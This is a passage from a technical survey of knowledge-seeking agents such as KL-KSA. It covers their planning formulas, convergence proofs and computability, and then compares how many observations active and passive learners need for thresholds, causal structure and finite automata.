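To plan several steps ahead, the agent uses the same kind of calculation as AIXI. Let G(a | h) be the expected gain from taking action a after history h. Sun and colleagues define the value of having n steps left as

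Vₙ(h) = max(a) [ G(a | h) + Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · Vₙ₋₁(h, a, e) ],

where V₀ is zero. The formula gives an action credit for what it reveals immediately and for the situation that it leads to. An action that reveals nothing can therefore be the best choice.

Suppose the agent has a fourth action, "Unlock", which always returns the same percept but opens a cabinet containing a perfect instrument. The agent can then take the action "Measure", which returns 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. With one step left, Unlock is worth 0 bits and Test is worth 0.531 bits, so the agent runs the test. With two steps left, testing twice is worth 0.742 bits, while unlocking the cabinet and then measuring is worth 0 + 1 = 1 bit, so the agent unlocks the cabinet.

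An agent that looked only one step ahead would never open the cabinet, because another test always has some expected gain and unlocking has no immediate gain. It would approach certainty only by repeating Test. If Test were not available, it would value Wait, Noise and Unlock at zero and might wait forever. Discounting future gains has a similar effect. If the agent discounts a gain in the next step by a factor γ, unlocking first is worth γ and testing twice is worth 0.531 + 0.211γ, so an agent with two steps left leaves the cabinet closed when γ is below 0.67.

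Designers of real experiments also plan for cumulative information gain. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a neural network chooses each experiment based on the results so far. Its objective is the total gain over the entire sequence, so it can account for how an early choice affects later ones.

An exact calculation soon becomes impossible, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. With four actions and eight percepts, there are about 34 million futures over five steps and more than 10¹⁵ over ten.

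Looking ahead without limit can cause a different problem, because the total expected information gain may be infinite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each toss reveals a little less than the one before, but the total information grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of tosses. Leike uses a finite horizon, and notes that one can also discount later gains or start with a prior that has finite entropy. An agent with a finite horizon ignores differences between hypotheses that could only show up after the horizon ends. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. An agent whose horizon ends before then expects no information from testing it.

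### From Lindley's experiments to unknown worlds

Long before KL-KSA, Lindley (1956) derived the quantity it maximizes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. The measure depends on what the experimenter already knows, expressed as a prior distribution. Lindley used it to design experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he suggested using the negative entropy of the final posterior as the experimenter's utility. This leads to the same choices as maximizing the fall in entropy, since the entropy before the experiment is the same for all the options. The measure is still widely used, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* describes the goal of its field as finding the designs that maximize it.

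In this tradition, the unknown is usually a parameter of a model that the experimenter has already written down, such as the strength of a drug's effect. For Orseau and colleagues, the unknown is the entire environment, and the percepts it produces may depend on everything that has happened before. An experiment can break the instrument, open a cabinet or work only once, and the agent includes these effects in its plan if its hypotheses describe them. KL-KSA works with any countable list of stochastic environments and any prior. Orseau and colleagues are most interested in the list of all computable stochastic environments with a universal prior.

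Researchers had used information gain for agents that explore before KL-KSA appeared in 2013. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses KL-KSA's goal as the mutual information between the environment and the agent's future sensor values, and credits Storck and colleagues with an earlier knowledge-seeking agent in 1995. Sun and colleagues' planning formula also allows predictions that depend on the full history, but they developed a practical method only for finite-state worlds in which the latest observation contains everything relevant. KL-KSA added the universal class of environments and theorems about what the agent eventually learns in it.

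KL-KSA takes the entire environment as the unknown, so learning about any difference between two hypotheses counts as knowledge. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, by contrast, mentions nuisance parameters, which a model needs but the experimenter has no interest in learning. Suppose the box also has a label with an eight-digit serial number, and all numbers are equally probable. Reading the label yields 26.6 bits, so the agent reads it before running a test worth 0.531 bits. A person who wanted to know whether A or B was true would probably run the test first.

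Unlike noise, the serial number is informative, but only the first time the agent looks at it. The boundary between information and noise depends on the agent's hypotheses. Suppose they all described a machine with a fixed sequence of three symbols instead of random ones, and all 512 possible sequences were equally probable. The Noise action would then yield 9 bits of information, 3 at each of the next three steps, as the agent found out which sequence the machine contained, whereas the same percepts yield none if the agent models the symbols as random. The agent treats a source as noise only if a hypothesis that describes it as random has enough weight. Aslanides, citing Orseau, calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior".

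### Environments that may end

With a universal prior, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. This is because some programs in the prior eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove all the programs that do (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

Leike and Hutter show how the missing probability can mislead the Shannon agent even when no hypothesis contains ordinary noise. Their agent has one step left and two equally probable hypotheses. Action α returns a percept with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. The percept is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, so seeing it would show which hypothesis is true. Action β returns the percept 0 with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, and otherwise the environment ends. Applying the entropy formula to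 these probabilities gives 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or 0.432 bits, for α and 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

Leike and Hutter correct this by normalizing the mixture, rescaling its probabilities at each step so that they add to one. The two percepts of α then have a probability of 0.5 each and an entropy of 1 bit. The single percept of β has a probability of 1 and no entropy, so the agent chooses α. Normalization works here because it ignores the possibility that the environment ends. If the ending were counted as a third percept, it would be another source of noise. β would have an entropy of 1 bit and α only 0.57 bits, so the Shannon agent would choose β again. The expected information gain would still be higher for α, at 0.1 bits against zero for β.

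Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing probability: the chance that the agent dies, or ignorance about what comes next. The choice matters for their generalization of AIXI, which can maximize any continuous utility function of its history and includes the Square and Shannon agents as special cases. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of an infinite history determines that history's utility to any desired precision.

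Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and nothing afterwards. An agent that does not discount later rewards always does better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever.

If the missing probability is a chance of death, the utility function must also assign a value to histories that stop. For a knowledge-seeking agent, this means deciding how much a discovery made just before the history ends is worth. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

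## What is proved about the information-seeking agent

Two theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected information gain will learn its world. Under those conditions, it can't work through an endless supply of easy questions without reaching a hard one, or keep postponing a decisive test forever. The first theorem covers deterministic worlds and applies to both the Shannon agent and KL-KSA, while the second covers stochastic worlds and applies only to KL-KSA.

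### Worlds without chance

The first theorem, as Leike and Hutter state it, is that entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. This means that the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero. The definition is the one used for reward-seeking agents, except that value here means information. The theorem therefore does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for reward in all computable environments.

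Guarantees are easier to prove for information than for reward because the information available within a fixed number of steps shrinks as the agent learns, until even the best plan would gain little. Reward doesn't have to shrink. An environment can give a reward of 1 per step forever to an agent that finds the right action, so the gap between that agent and one that never finds it can last forever.

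In a deterministic world, one can see this from the surviving weight, the total prior weight of the hypotheses that the history has not refuted. This weight never rises, and it never falls below w_μ, because no percept refutes the true hypothesis. Suppose w_μ is 2^(−20), and the agent considers plans with two possible outcomes. If a plan has an entropy of at least 0.47 bits, its likelier outcome has a probability below 0.9, so either outcome refutes at least a tenth of the surviving weight. The agent can carry out at most 131 such plans, because one more would push the surviving weight below 2^(−20). After that, every plan with two outcomes has an entropy below 0.47 bits. The same reasoning works for any smaller positive entropy and any finite number of outcomes, although the maximum number of plans is larger.

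Orseau proved the original version of this theorem in 2011 for a class of horizon functions, which are rules for how far ahead the agent looks at each step. He later told MIRI that his convergence proof works only for deterministic environments. With noise, an improbable percept need not rule out any environment, so the total weight of the surviving environments may stop falling while the entropy is still high.

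### Predicting the results of actions not taken

For stochastic worlds, Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. On-policy convergence, which every Bayesian agent has if its hypotheses include the true environment, does not guarantee this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, write out a proof for a related agent called Inq, which seeks rewards but sometimes follows a plan chosen for its expected information gain. KL-KSA always follows such plans, so the same argument is simpler for it and has three steps.

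The first step is a budget. However many plans the agent carries out, it cannot expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its prior, Ent(w). This expectation uses the mixture's probabilities, and the truth may differ from the mixture. But the mixture includes the truth with weight w_μ, and the expected gain of a plan is never negative. Under the true environment, the expected sum of these gains is therefore at most

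Ent(w) / w_μ.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Its prior entropy is 1 bit, so the limit is 2 bits. If it completes each plan before starting the next, it will on average start at most 20 plans with an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more. If it reconsiders at every step, its plans overlap, and the same information could be counted several times. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by sorting plans of m steps into m groups, so that plans within a group start m steps apart and do not overlap. The limit applies to each group, so the total for all groups is at most m times the limit, which is still finite. An infinite series of gains can only have a finite sum if the gains shrink to zero, so with probability one the expected gain from the best plan approaches zero.

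The second step extends this from the best plan to all the others. The agent chose the plan with the highest expected gain, so every other plan of that length has at most the same gain. As in the formula for a single action, the expected gain of a plan is a weighted sum of divergences, one for each hypothesis. None of them is negative, and one belongs to the truth. For every plan, it follows that

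KL(μ, ξ) ≤ (expected gain of the best plan) / (current weight of μ).

If the best plan is expected to yield 0.0001 bits and the truth has a weight of 0.5, every plan of that length has a divergence of at most 0.0002 bits. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the squared error in the probability of any outcome is at most the divergence. The probability the agent assigns to any outcome of any such plan is therefore off by at most about 0.014, even for plans it will never carry out.

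The third step shows that, with probability one, the weight of μ does not also shrink towards zero. If it did, this inequality would be useless. Cohen and colleagues use the reciprocal of the weight, whose expected next value under the true environment always equals its current value. In the earlier example, A had weight 0.5, so the reciprocal was 2. If A is true, the test raises the weight to 0.9 with probability 0.9 and lowers it to 0.1 with probability 0.1. The expected reciprocal is 0.9 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × (1/0.1), which is again 2. Because the reciprocal has this property and is never negative, it is a nonnegative martingale, and with probability one it converges to a finite number. The weight of μ therefore stays above some positive number. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent.

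The watcher from the first example fails at the second step. Shaking the box once would yield 0.28 bits on average, but the watcher never chooses actions for the information they provide, so the 0.28 bits remain available forever. Dogmatic priors also constrain KL-KSA much less, because it treats the reward as another observation. If its prior gives 99 percent of the weight to permanent punishment for deviating from a policy and 1 percent to a reward of 1, deviating yields 0.08 bits on average and staying yields none, so KL-KSA deviates.

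### A prior with infinite entropy

The budget in the first step is only useful if Ent(w) is finite, and the entropy of Solomonoff's universal prior is infinite. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can add up to one or less and still have infinite entropy if they fall slowly enough. Suppose hypothesis n has weight proportional to 1/(n (log n)²). These weights have a finite sum. Their entropy is the sum of each weight times the logarithm of its reciprocal. That logarithm is roughly log n, so the terms are roughly proportional to 1/(n log n), and their sum is infinite. The universal prior falls at least this slowly, because a program can specify the nth environment on a list by its number, which takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.

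Cohen and colleagues change the prior slightly. They set the weight of an environment proportional to

2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)),

with ε above zero, and credit Orseau and colleagues with the proof that its entropy is finite. With ε = 0.1, an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−11) instead of 2^(−10), and one with a 1,000-bit program has 2^(−1,100) instead of 2^(−1,000), before rescaling. Every computable environment still has positive weight. In the entropy, the extra factor 2^(−εK) shrinks faster than K grows, which makes the sum finite.

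Lattimore proves in *Theory of general reinforcement learning* that a prior with finite entropy keeps the information value of a plan finite for an agent that looks ahead without limit. An agent with a finite lifetime does not need such a prior to define its goal, and Leike and Hutter use the ordinary universal prior for these agents.

For plans of fixed length, finite entropy seems to matter more for the proof than for the learning itself. Leike proves a related lemma that holds for any positive prior. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same event, instead of KL divergence. This distance is never more than 1, so a few improbable hypotheses with enormous divergences cannot make the total infinite. Leike shows that the average distance between the hypotheses and the mixture shrinks to zero under any policy. If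 there are finitely many possible percepts, a small average distance implies a small expected information gain over a fixed number of steps. The second and third steps of the argument then work as before.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The proof assumes that the agent completes its informative plans, and whether it does depends on how it discounts the future. Suppose a perfect instrument can settle a question worth 1 bit at any time, and an agent without discounting always looks two steps ahead. Measuring now and measuring at the next step are both worth 1 bit. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, its two-step window moves forward and it faces the same tie again, so it may never measure anything. A constant discount factor of 0.9 solves the problem by making an immediate measurement worth 1 and a delayed one 0.9. Leike notes that with time-consistent discounting, an agent has no reason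 to abandon a plan just because time has passed.

Inq needs a different safeguard because it decides at random at each step whether to explore. Cohen and colleagues let it resume plans it started earlier, so it always has some chance of finishing a plan of any length. If Inq had no chance of finishing a plan, the plan's expected gain would not limit the errors in Inq's beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues also assume a bounded horizon, which means the agent does not look further and further ahead as it ages. A constant discount factor meets this condition. With a factor of 0.9, the horizon stays at about 22 steps. The condition matters because the proof shows only that predictions over any fixed number of steps become accurate. Suppose that at step t the agent's error over the next k steps is k/t. If k stays at 22, the error falls to 0.022 by step 1,000 and continues towards zero. But if the agent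 looks t steps ahead at step t, k equals t and the error is always 1.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that this would prevent Inq from being strongly optimal for reward with an unbounded horizon. They suspect, more tentatively, that no agent could achieve this kind of optimality in all computable environments. They don't prove either conjecture in their paper.

### What the agent may never learn

Orseau and colleagues describe KL-KSA as learning the true environment "in the sense that it learns to predict" what untried actions would do. An agent can do this without identifying the true hypothesis. Suppose nobody can open the box, and two hypotheses agree that it holds a marble but disagree about whether the marble is red or blue. Both predict the same results for every action, so the agent predicts every shake correctly but never learns the color. The proof shows that the weight of the true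 hypothesis does not shrink to zero, but it does not show that the weight approaches one.

Whether two hypotheses are separable depends on the actions available. If the agent finds a key to the box, it has a reason to look inside, because learning the color would give it 1 bit of information. If reaching the key takes more moves than the agent's horizon allows, the agent can predict the results of shorter plans perfectly and still not know the color.

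The theorem also covers only what can still happen. If the agent drops the box into the sea before shaking it, no later action can show what the box held. Both hypotheses about its contents then predict the same percepts, so the agent can predict the results of its remaining options perfectly without knowing what it would have heard if it had shaken the box. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about reward with an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on, whatever it does. This agent is asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from its new position. Orseau and colleagues have a separate result that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps.

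Finally, the truth has to be on the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues consider this a very modest assumption when the list contains all computable stochastic environments, but it is much stronger when the list is a short one written by an engineer. If every hypothesis on the list makes the same wrong prediction about an action, the expected information gain from trying it is zero.

### How hard the agent is to compute

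No computer can run either agent exactly with the universal prior. Leike and Hutter place the problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. The lowest level contains everything that an ordinary program can calculate. The next level contains the limit-computable functions, which an ordinary program can only approach. As with an anytime algorithm, one can stop the program at any moment and read off a provisional answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but there is no general way to tell how long is enough.

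The universal mixture is an example. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total for each program that prints the percepts in question. The total approaches the mixture's probability from below, but a program that has printed nothing for an hour may still print those percepts later and raise the total.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for agents with a finite lifetime and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a limit-computable policy whose information value is always within ε of the best possible. This holds for both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent. Exactly optimal policies exist one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. To approach one of these, an anytime algorithm would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop.

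The tolerance matters so much because of ties. Suppose two experiments are each worth exactly 0.5 bits. An anytime algorithm might estimate them at 0.499 and 0.501, then at 0.5001 and 0.4999, and the apparent winner could keep changing forever. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 bits can keep its current choice unless the other experiment looks better by more than 0.005 bits. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the agent stops switching. An agent that must find the exact optimum cannot ignore any difference, because even a tiny one might be real.

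Leike and Hutter have proved only an upper bound on how hard exactly optimal policies are to compute. They expect that the policies are actually that hard, but list this as an open question.

The result also depends on how one handles programs that eventually stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter use a normalization that keeps the mixture limit computable. They prove that if one instead removes the contribution of every program that stops, the resulting mixture is not limit computable for at least some universal computers. To calculate it, one would have to know which programs print forever, and a program that has printed a million symbols may still stop.

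Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for an ideal model, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach has no practical use. This is a weak requirement, since a program can meet it and still take longer than the age of the universe to get close to the ideal. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq is computable when the list of environments is finite.

### No limit on the number of steps

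Both theorems describe what happens as the number of steps grows without limit. Neither gives a number of steps after which the agent's predictions are accurate.

No single deadline could hold for the class of all computable environments. Leike describes a family of worlds in which a path opens at step k, with a different k in each world. Before step k, exploring the path reveals nothing about what lies beyond it. For any deadline, the path opens later in some of these worlds. An agent may accurately predict the results of all its available options for a million steps and then face a part of the world about which it knows nothing. The bound of Ent(w)/w_μ limits the total information such openings can offer, but not when they occur.

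That budget can also be enormous. For a passive learner in a world with a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's bound limits the total error under the universal prior to 20 bits. The corresponding limit on the information available to KL-KSA is the prior's entropy divided by w_μ, which is at least a million times that entropy. For a 1,000-bit world, the factor is at least 2^1,000. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may learn much faster. But some worlds do require about a million attempts, such as Hutter's lock with a 20-bit code, where each wrong code rules out only one possibility.

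The agent also cannot tell when it has learned enough. It can, at least in principle, calculate the expected information gain of its best plan without knowing the truth, but to derive a limit on its errors from this, it would need to know how much weight it currently gives the true hypothesis. Suppose it gives 99.9 percent of its weight to a false hypothesis and 0.1 percent to the truth, and a single test would show with certainty which is true. The expected gain of the test is only 0.011 bits, so the agent seems to have almost nothing left to learn, but its prediction for the test diverges from the truth by 10 bits. KL-KSA will still run the test if no other plan offers more, whereas an agent that stopped exploring once the expected gain fell below 0.02 bits would never discover its mistake. Leike notes a similar obstacle to exploring first and collecting rewards afterwards. The agent would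 have to switch once its policy was close enough to the best one, which it cannot check without knowing the true environment.

More limited guarantees are possible. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) combine a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and bound the combined algorithm's sample complexity in a very general class of history-based environments. Sample complexity is the number of steps at which an agent's value falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount, and the bound on it holds except with a chosen probability. The bound doesn't limit when the last of these steps occurs, so it can hold even if a path opens very late. Lattimore and Hutter also prove lower bounds and show that their algorithm adapts when an environment is easier than the worst case.

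Their guarantee applies to a reward-seeking agent. The convergence theorems for KL-KSA give no comparable count, and they do not show whether KL-KSA would know more about its world after a thousand steps than an agent that chose its actions at random.

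## How many observations an experimenter saves

Researchers have counted how many observations learners simpler than KL-KSA need to find an answer when, like KL-KSA, they choose their own tests. The saving depends heavily on the question. Some questions take ten chosen tests, compared with more than a thousand random observations. Others take about equally long either way, and some can't be answered by a learner that cannot intervene. These counts matter most outside simulations. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, point out that an agent is usually limited by computing power in a simulator but often by the amount of data in a real environment.

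### The most that one percept can reveal

If a percept is one of k symbols, its entropy is at most log₂ k bits, and on average an agent cannot gain more information from a percept than its entropy. An agent with N equally probable theories needs log₂ N bits to know which is true. To identify the true theory with certainty, it therefore needs an average of at least

log₂ N / log₂ k steps.

With 1,024 theories and yes/no percepts, this is 10 steps. With percepts from an alphabet of 32 symbols, it is 2.

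Noise reduces the maximum information an answer can carry. If every yes/no answer is wrong one time in ten, that maximum is 0.531 bits, so the agent needs at least 19 questions to expect to gain 10 bits.

A passive learner has the same ceiling on information per observation, so an experimenter can save steps only if passive observations fall short of it. If random observations provide 0.9 bits each, out of a possible 1 bit, choosing observations can save at most 10 percent of the steps.

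### Searching for a threshold

Suppose the box in the earlier example with the scale and the lamp holds between 1 and 1,024 marbles instead of at most eight, and all counts are equally likely. The agent first sets the scale to 512, and either result rules out half of the counts. It then keeps setting the scale to the middle of the remaining range, and after 10 readings in total it knows the exact count.

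Now suppose the learner receives readings at random settings between 1 and 1,023. To be sure that the count is 700, it must see the lamp lit at 699 and dark at 700. On average, it needs about 512 readings to see either one of these settings and another 1,023 to see the other, or about 1,535 in total.

Random readings are quite informative at first, with the first yielding 0.72 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the best setting. But once only ten counts remain possible, just 9 of the 1,023 settings can give the learner new information, so it could already predict the results of more than 99 percent of its random readings.

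Machine-learning researchers call the two approaches active and passive learning. In the usual form of active learning, the learner chooses examples from a large pool, requests the correct answer, or label, for each, and tries to use few labels. A passive learner gets labels for random examples. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard result that, for thresholds without noise, a learner that may misclassify a share ε of future examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels with active learning and 1/ε with passive learning.

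| Permitted error ε | Chosen tests | Random examples, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

In more than one dimension, the saving is often large but no longer exponential. Suppose an agent measures brightness at points in a d-dimensional space, and the brightness is constant except for a jump at an unknown boundary. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best possible error after n measurements shrinks as n^(−1/d) for passive learning and as n^(−1/(d−1)) for active learning. Active learning does better because it can concentrate measurements near the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the space. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.01 in two dimensions takes 10,000 passive measurements or 100 active ones. In three dimensions,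 it takes a million passive measurements or 10,000 active ones. In ten dimensions, an active learner still needs only a hundredth as many measurements as a passive one for the same error, but that is 10¹⁸ measurements.

### Causes that an observer cannot separate

Suppose two dials on a machine always rise and fall together. The left dial may drive the right one, or the right one may drive the left. If both theories predict the same readings, watching the dials can't show which theory is correct. An experimenter can turn the left dial by hand and see whether the right one follows.

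*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments a learner needs to find all causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, the learner may randomize some variables, setting their values by chance so that their usual causes no longer affect them. The learner sees only which variables are statistically independent of each other, and under what conditions.

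Passive data can reveal some causal directions. If two independent variables both influence a third, they become correlated among cases where the third has a particular value, and this pattern shows which way the influence runs. But if every variable directly influences all the later ones, no two variables are independent under any condition. Every order of the variables then predicts the same pattern. With ten variables, this method cannot distinguish between the 3,628,800 possible orders, however much passive data is collected.

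If the experimenter randomizes exactly one of two variables and they are still associated, the randomized variable influences the other. If the association disappears, the influence may run the other way or there may be none. To find out which, the experimenter can randomize the other variable instead, or randomize neither and check for a direct connection. The experimenter learns nothing about the pair by randomizing both at once.

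If the experimenter randomizes one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough. In the worst case they are also necessary, even if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose each experiment. Randomizing many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can number them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomizes exactly one of them. A fourth experiment, without any intervention, shows which pairs have a direct connection. In general, log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough, with the logarithm rounded down.

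If the experimenter can randomize at most k of the N variables at once, and k is less than N/2, the worst case takes (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k experiments. For 1,024 variables, the counts are as follows.

| Most variables randomized at once | Experiments in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 16 | 191 |
| 128 | 35 |
| No limit | 11 |

These numbers count experiments, not observations. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment shows the independence relations exactly, which in practice takes many observations. They also assume no feedback loops, no unmeasured common causes and no distortion from how the sample was selected. If a hidden motor might drive both dials, the experimenter would have a third theory to test when the readings are correlated.

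### Ruling out one theory at a time

Choosing tests saves little if each test can rule out only one theory. Suppose one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a marble, and the agent can open one box per step. Opening a box yields only 0.011 bits on average, because the box is almost certainly empty. The agent opens about 512 boxes before it finds the marble, whatever order it chooses. A learner that is shown a random box at each step, with repeats allowed, needs about 1,024 steps. Choosing saves half of the steps by avoiding repeats, compared with more than 99 percent in the search for the threshold.

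In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta shows that this problem arises even in simple classes of hypotheses. In one case, the data points lie on a circle, and a straight line separates the positive ones from the negative ones. If the line cuts off only a thin slice, the learner has to query a point in that slice before it can locate the line. Some of these hypotheses need on the order of 1/ε labels with any method, as in passive learning.

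Other hypotheses in the same class are much easier to identify. Suppose marbles fill an unbroken run of 256 boxes in a row of 1,024. The agent opens random boxes until it finds a marble, which takes about four tries. It then locates each end of the run with a binary search of at most 10 steps, so it opens about 24 boxes in total. Dasgupta points out in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that in the circle example, too, an active learner needs only on the order of log m labels on average if all ways of dividing m points are equally probable.

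Averaging does not always help. Dasgupta proves that if a fixed number of marbles (two or more) lie in separate boxes and at least half of the boxes are empty, any strategy must open at least an eighth of the boxes on average.

The saving also depends on which tests are available. If the agent could weigh any group of boxes, it would find a single marble among 1,024 boxes in 10 weighings, even though the theories are the same as before. In Dasgupta's geometric version, the pool contains a few examples of another kind that split the difficult hypotheses evenly. The number of labels falls to the order of log(1/ε), but the learner may have to search an enormous pool to find them.

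An agent can sometimes learn the code of a combination lock faster by watching than by experimenting. If the agent can try one code per minute on Hutter's lock with a 20-bit code, it needs an average of 524,288 attempts, or about a year. If the owner opens the lock once a day in full view, an observer learns the code within a day.

The observer stays within the limit on how much information one observation can carry. Trying a code produces one of two percepts, "open" or "closed", and so gives at most one bit, while seeing the owner enter the code produces one of about a million percepts and gives 20 bits. The observer does not have to search for the code because the owner already knows it.

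An information-seeking agent would also wait in this case. Trying a code yields about 0.00002 bits on average. If the owner has a 1 in 1,440 chance of arriving in any minute, watching for a minute yields about 0.014 bits, almost 700 times as much. KL-KSA therefore watches if it cannot do both at once and its hypotheses include an owner who visits.

### Machines with hidden states

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols, changes state after each one, and then accepts or rejects the string. Learning an automaton from its behavior can require experiments as well as observations that the learner could not easily produce itself.

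Dana Angluin's algorithm L* uses two kinds of query. The learner can ask whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton to a teacher. The teacher either confirms the proposal or provides a counterexample, a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017).

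L* tests whether two opening strings lead to the same state by adding the same endings to both. If any ending leads to acceptance for one and rejection for the other, the openings must lead to different states. If no ending tried so far separates them, L* provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. A counterexample then shows that the proposal has merged at least two states, so an automaton with n states takes at most n proposals.

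Learning from a given set of examples can be much harder. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given data is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. The obstacle is mainly computation, not a lack of data. For automata with 100 states and two input symbols, a counting argument shows that about 100,000 random examples are enough to give 95 percent confidence that any 100-state automaton that fits them all will be right on 99 percent of further examples from the same source. But finding such an automaton may take far too long. Angluin's learner avoids this search because it chooses strings that separate the states directly.

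However, according to a lecture page from the University of Warsaw, a learner that can only ask about individual strings can never settle which automaton is the true one, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. A known limit on the number of states would remove this problem, but the learner might still need an exponential number of queries. Ron and Rubinfeld describe Angluin's proof of this, which uses an automaton that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of n steps leads to its accepting state, and every other sequence produces only zeros. The counterexample in L* solves this problem by showing the learner a sequence that works.

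These hardness results concern the worst case. In *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) let an adversary choose how the states connect but assign each state's output at random. Most of these automata can be learned efficiently from a random sequence of inputs, without the learner choosing any. Random outputs soon distinguish the states from one another, unlike the outputs of a combination lock, which are the same in almost every state.

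An automaton can also have a huge number of states and still be simple to learn. Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, measure an automaton by its diversity, the number of tests that are really different. A row of 20 lamps, each with its own switch, has about a million states. But every test is equivalent to checking either that a particular lamp is on or that it is off, so the diversity is 40. Their learning method runs in time polynomial in the diversity for automata in which no input merges two states. An experimenter can therefore learn the lamps without visiting each of the million states.

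### Greedy choices and complete plans

Because exact planning over many steps is impractical, many methods are greedy, which means that they choose whichever test looks best one step ahead.

For noiseless yes/no tests, the greedy method chooses the test that splits the remaining weight most evenly. In the search for the threshold, this is binary search, and no plan could do better. Dasgupta proves that, in general, the greedy method needs on average at most 4 · ln(1/p) times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the smallest prior weight of any hypothesis. For 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, this factor is about 28.

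Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain this success with a form of diminishing returns. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of each test never rises as the agent sees more results. This holds when benefit is measured as the prior weight that a test refutes. In the threshold example, the setting 1,000 refutes 4.6 percent of the prior weight on average if the agent uses it first, but only 2.3 percent if the agent already knows that the count is above 976. The expected information gain from this setting instead rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a proof based on diminishing returns has to use the refuted weight.

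If the benefit also never falls as the learner adds tests, Golovin and Krause show that a greedy learner gets at least 63 percent of the benefit the best plan could get with the same number of tests. Their original bound on the number of tests needed to finish a task contained an error, and the corrected version had a squared logarithm. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) has since restored the single logarithm, up to a constant factor, which brings the general theory back in line with Dasgupta's result. A much better guarantee is unlikely, because *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) proves that improving on a logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general.

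That factor can be large when some hypotheses are very improbable. Dasgupta describes cases with 2n + 1 hypotheses in which the best plan takes fewer than 3 tests on average and the greedy method takes at least n/2. In such a case with 201 hypotheses, the greedy method takes at least 50 tests.

It can also fail badly when the learner cares about only part of the truth. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give an example. A machine contains a secret 10-digit binary number and a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The machine displays the number unchanged if the switch is on, and changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 if it is off. The agent can read the switch, read any displayed digit, or guess the entire number and learn whether the guess is right.

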